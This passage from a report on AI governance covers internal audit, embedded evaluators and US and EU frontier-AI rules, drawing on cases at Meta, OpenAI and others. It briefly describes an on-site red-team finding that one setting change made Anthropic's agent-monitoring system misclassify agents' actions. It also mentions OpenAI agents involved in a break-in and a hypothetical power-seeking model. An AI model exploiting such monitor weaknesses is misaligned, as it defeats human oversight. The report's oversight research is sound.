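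At an AI developer, auditors could examine how staff choose tests, and could challenge biased interpretations of the results. They could attend meetings and interview staff to find out whether the company follows the intent of its safety framework or only completes the required steps. Because auditors question methods and standards, they might catch problems in work that reviewers have already approved. An auditor who sampled Meta's chatbot rules could have asked why their examples contradicted the company's ban on sexualizing children.

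Schuett cites studies from other industries that link internal audit with stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. These findings are mostly associations, and well-run companies may simply be more likely to have good auditors. He also acknowledges that internal audit slows work down, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on whether individual auditors can recognize a bad practice. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) adds the practical problem of balancing auditors' independence against the need to keep technical secrets.

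Reporting to the board helps only if the board can overrule management. Zuckerberg chairs Meta's board and controls a majority of shareholder votes. An auditor could have told the directors that the company had turned down parental controls, but the directors could hardly have forced him to reverse that decision.

Schuett suggests that internal auditors could also receive reports from whistleblowers. He gives the example of an engineer who sees early signs that a model seeks power, while a research lead wants to release the model and threatens to fire anyone who speaks up. The engineer needs to be able to tell someone who doesn't work for the research lead or the lead's bosses.

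Legal protection can help such an employee go outside the company. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report a serious danger, but only if their work involves assessing or managing critical safety incidents and the danger arises from a catastrophic risk, such as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident. Ravi Sinha's objection to underage romantic companions at Meta would not have qualified. Whistleblowing also cannot help when nobody sees a problem, as at CarCorp.

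### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators usually test a model through an interface that the developer provides, so they can't see how the developer's staff use and supervise it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for placing evaluators in the developer's offices with the same access as an employee who does similar work. They would start by assessing how the company monitors its own AI agents, what those agents are permitted to do, and how well aligned its models are.

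In March 2026, METR had one person spend three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. The exercise found several previously unknown weaknesses. In one case, changing a single setting made the system misclassify what agents were doing, which greatly reduced the chance that it would monitor them. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is the most direct evidence that outsiders on site can find small technical details that a launch review would probably miss.

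A second assessment was more difficult. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the company's agents had done. They could ask staff how they had compiled the data, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts. But they could not question the model involved or directly access data on the relevant infrastructure. There was so much material that they left a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

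Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments instead of short visits, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely embarrassing. The evaluators would state whether the removals affected their conclusions. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board, and in the worst cases to a government body.

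An outside evaluator could have helped the two OpenAI employees who asked for better monitoring by taking the same concern to the board without risking a job at OpenAI. Employees may also tell an evaluator informally about things they have not raised with management. Charnock and colleagues mention this as a risk to companies' secrets, but it would be useful for safety.

The proposal has several weaknesses. Few organizations are qualified to do the work, and the three starting subjects would not cover Meta's chatbot rules or a missing category in a customer service assistant. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that an agreement could reassure developers by letting them withdraw before the evaluators publish, but developers would be most tempted to withdraw when the findings are bad.

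Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff may also begin to see its problems as the staff do. Aircraft certification is a cautionary example. The FAA allows some of a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, cited in a US House committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX, 39% of respondents in this role said they perceived potential "undue pressure". This is stronger evidence against relying on a company's own staff than against outside evaluators, who have a different employer. But the difference shrinks if the company pays the evaluators and decides whether to invite them back.

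Certain senior US bank examiners must wait one year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised, according to Charnock and colleagues. This reduces the temptation to please a future employer, although an examiner can still grow close to the people at the bank. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. The program's long life shows that permanent inspection is practical in a dangerous industry, but it doesn't show how many accidents the inspectors have prevented. Unlike the AI pilots, both examples involve inspectors who have legal powers and don't need an invitation.

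### What current rules would have reached

Most of the new American rules apply to the developers of the most capable models and deal with catastrophic risk. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the laws in California, New York and Illinois all center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

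The table applies each rule to the cases as if it had been in force and had covered the company at the time.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Decisions it might have reached |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | OpenAI's monitoring of its 2026 tests |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | The same monitoring, mainly after the incident |
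| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | OpenAI's use of its framework to test GPT-4o |
| EU AI Act's quality-management duties | Originally due in August 2026, with a proposal to postpone them | CarCorp's cutoff and possibly the hospital algorithm |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, as one way to meet duties that began in August 2025 | OpenAI's tests before a release |
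| White House accord | Voluntary, with first deadlines on December 31, 2026 | Depends on what the auditors examine |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | OpenAI's tests in 2024 and 2026 |

A law that enforces a company's own safety framework can do little about decisions the framework leaves to the company's discretion. SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's executives turned down the request for more monitoring. It requires frontier developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, usually every three months. A developer can also be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. But OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only at the Critical threshold, so the executives could refuse the request without obviously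 violating it.

New York's law works similarly but requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026), while California allows 15 days. Faster reporting could help other companies protect themselves, but companies report an incident only after something has gone wrong.

An Illinois law will go further by requiring large developers to hire a third party each year to check their compliance with it. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it the first state law of this kind. Such an auditor might have asked whether OpenAI gave its reviewers enough time with GPT-4o's test results. But if OpenAI's framework set no minimum time, the auditor might have had to accept a week.

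The EU's quality-management duties come closest to covering the everyday choices in this report. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have written procedures for design, testing, data labeling and change management, and to specify who is responsible for what. High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, which would probably cover CarCorp's model. The company would then have had to document how it chose and labeled its data, but it could still have documented the cutoff of 500 properly without asking which borrowers would lose out. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for such uses to as late as December 2027.

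The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks requires signatories to use qualified, independent outside evaluators, as Charnock and colleagues explain. This requirement might have added testers for GPT-4o, but outsiders who start a week before launch face the same constraints as employees.

The White House accord depends on voluntary cooperation. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to form internal teams to monitor model safety and to hire external auditors by the end of December 2026. By the end of January they are to have minimum standards for technical controls, and they aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The accord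 combines outside audits with review by a board committee, but a company could meet the December deadline for hiring auditors by signing a contract.

The draft SAFE AI Act is much stronger. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Evaluators who didn't answer to the company's executives could have insisted on more than a week to test GPT-4o, or on better monitoring before the 2026 tests. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling", which would leave states free to adopt stricter rules.

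The bill has one Republican sponsor and is far from becoming law. If it passed, the government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. Two competing bills would rely on independent organizations, rather than government testers, to verify companies' safety. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

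None of the frontier rules would clearly have covered Uber's braking pause, IBM's sales agent, the electricity company's missing category or Meta's romantic chatbots. These cases involve either companies that don't develop frontier models or harms well short of a catastrophe. Other laws can cover some of these cases, as consumer protection and public nuisance law did for Meta, but usually after people have been hurt.

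### Ritual, delay and executive power

Any of these procedures can become a formality. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) developed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners for *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*. They warned that people may misuse checklists that don't reflect practitioners' needs. For example, a product team could tick a box for "considered vulnerable customers" without identifying any. However, the researchers found that a checklist could formalize improvised practices and give more influence to employees who already push for fairness.

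Deng and colleagues want regulators to favor "substantive accountability over procedural compliance". A company could start by recording how often a review changes a product. If reviewers read 700 flagged changes in a year and no team altered anything in response, either the teams made no mistakes or the reviews had no effect. However, reviewers could inflate this measure by requesting trivial edits to look useful.

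Cost and delay are also serious objections. In the example with 300 changes a week, the trigger flags 30 and the reviewers read 15. If the other 15 wait for review, the backlog reaches 150 after ten weeks. If they don't, half of the flagged changes go ahead unreviewed. The company has to hire more reviewers, narrow the trigger or accept the risk, and it should make that choice openly.

Review can also delay safety improvements. Adding a category for customers with medical equipment would itself trigger the review required for new categories. When OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the flattery, waiting for a committee would have prolonged the harm. Companies can make urgent fixes and reversals at once and review them within a few days. But skipping review can also slow a company's work. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI said the Hugging Face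 incident had led to "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Critics could also say that incentives and executive power, not procedure, decide what happens. The cases partly support them. OpenAI's executives had the information they needed about monitoring, and Meta's managers understood what a parental control was for, so better paperwork would not have changed their minds. The fines in the new state laws are also small for these companies. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the annual revenue at which New York's law begins to apply.

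But this criticism doesn't explain CarCorp, where no executive insisted on the cutoff, and it doesn't fit Uber's missing pedestrian goal very well. A reviewer who asked a good question early might have changed either choice without conflict. Procedure and incentives also overlap. Ethics staff told Ahlawat and colleagues that legal requirements were their most effective argument, so a legal duty to review a change can give a weak reviewer more influence. The draft SAFE AI Act would affect incentives more directly by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

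When executives understand a risk and want to go ahead anyway, a veto or an independent evaluator can force them to take the decision to the board. If the chief executive also controls the board, as at Meta, the decision has to come from outside the company. New Mexico's lawsuit took more than two and a half years to produce restrictions on Meta's chatbots, and the restrictions apply only in that state.
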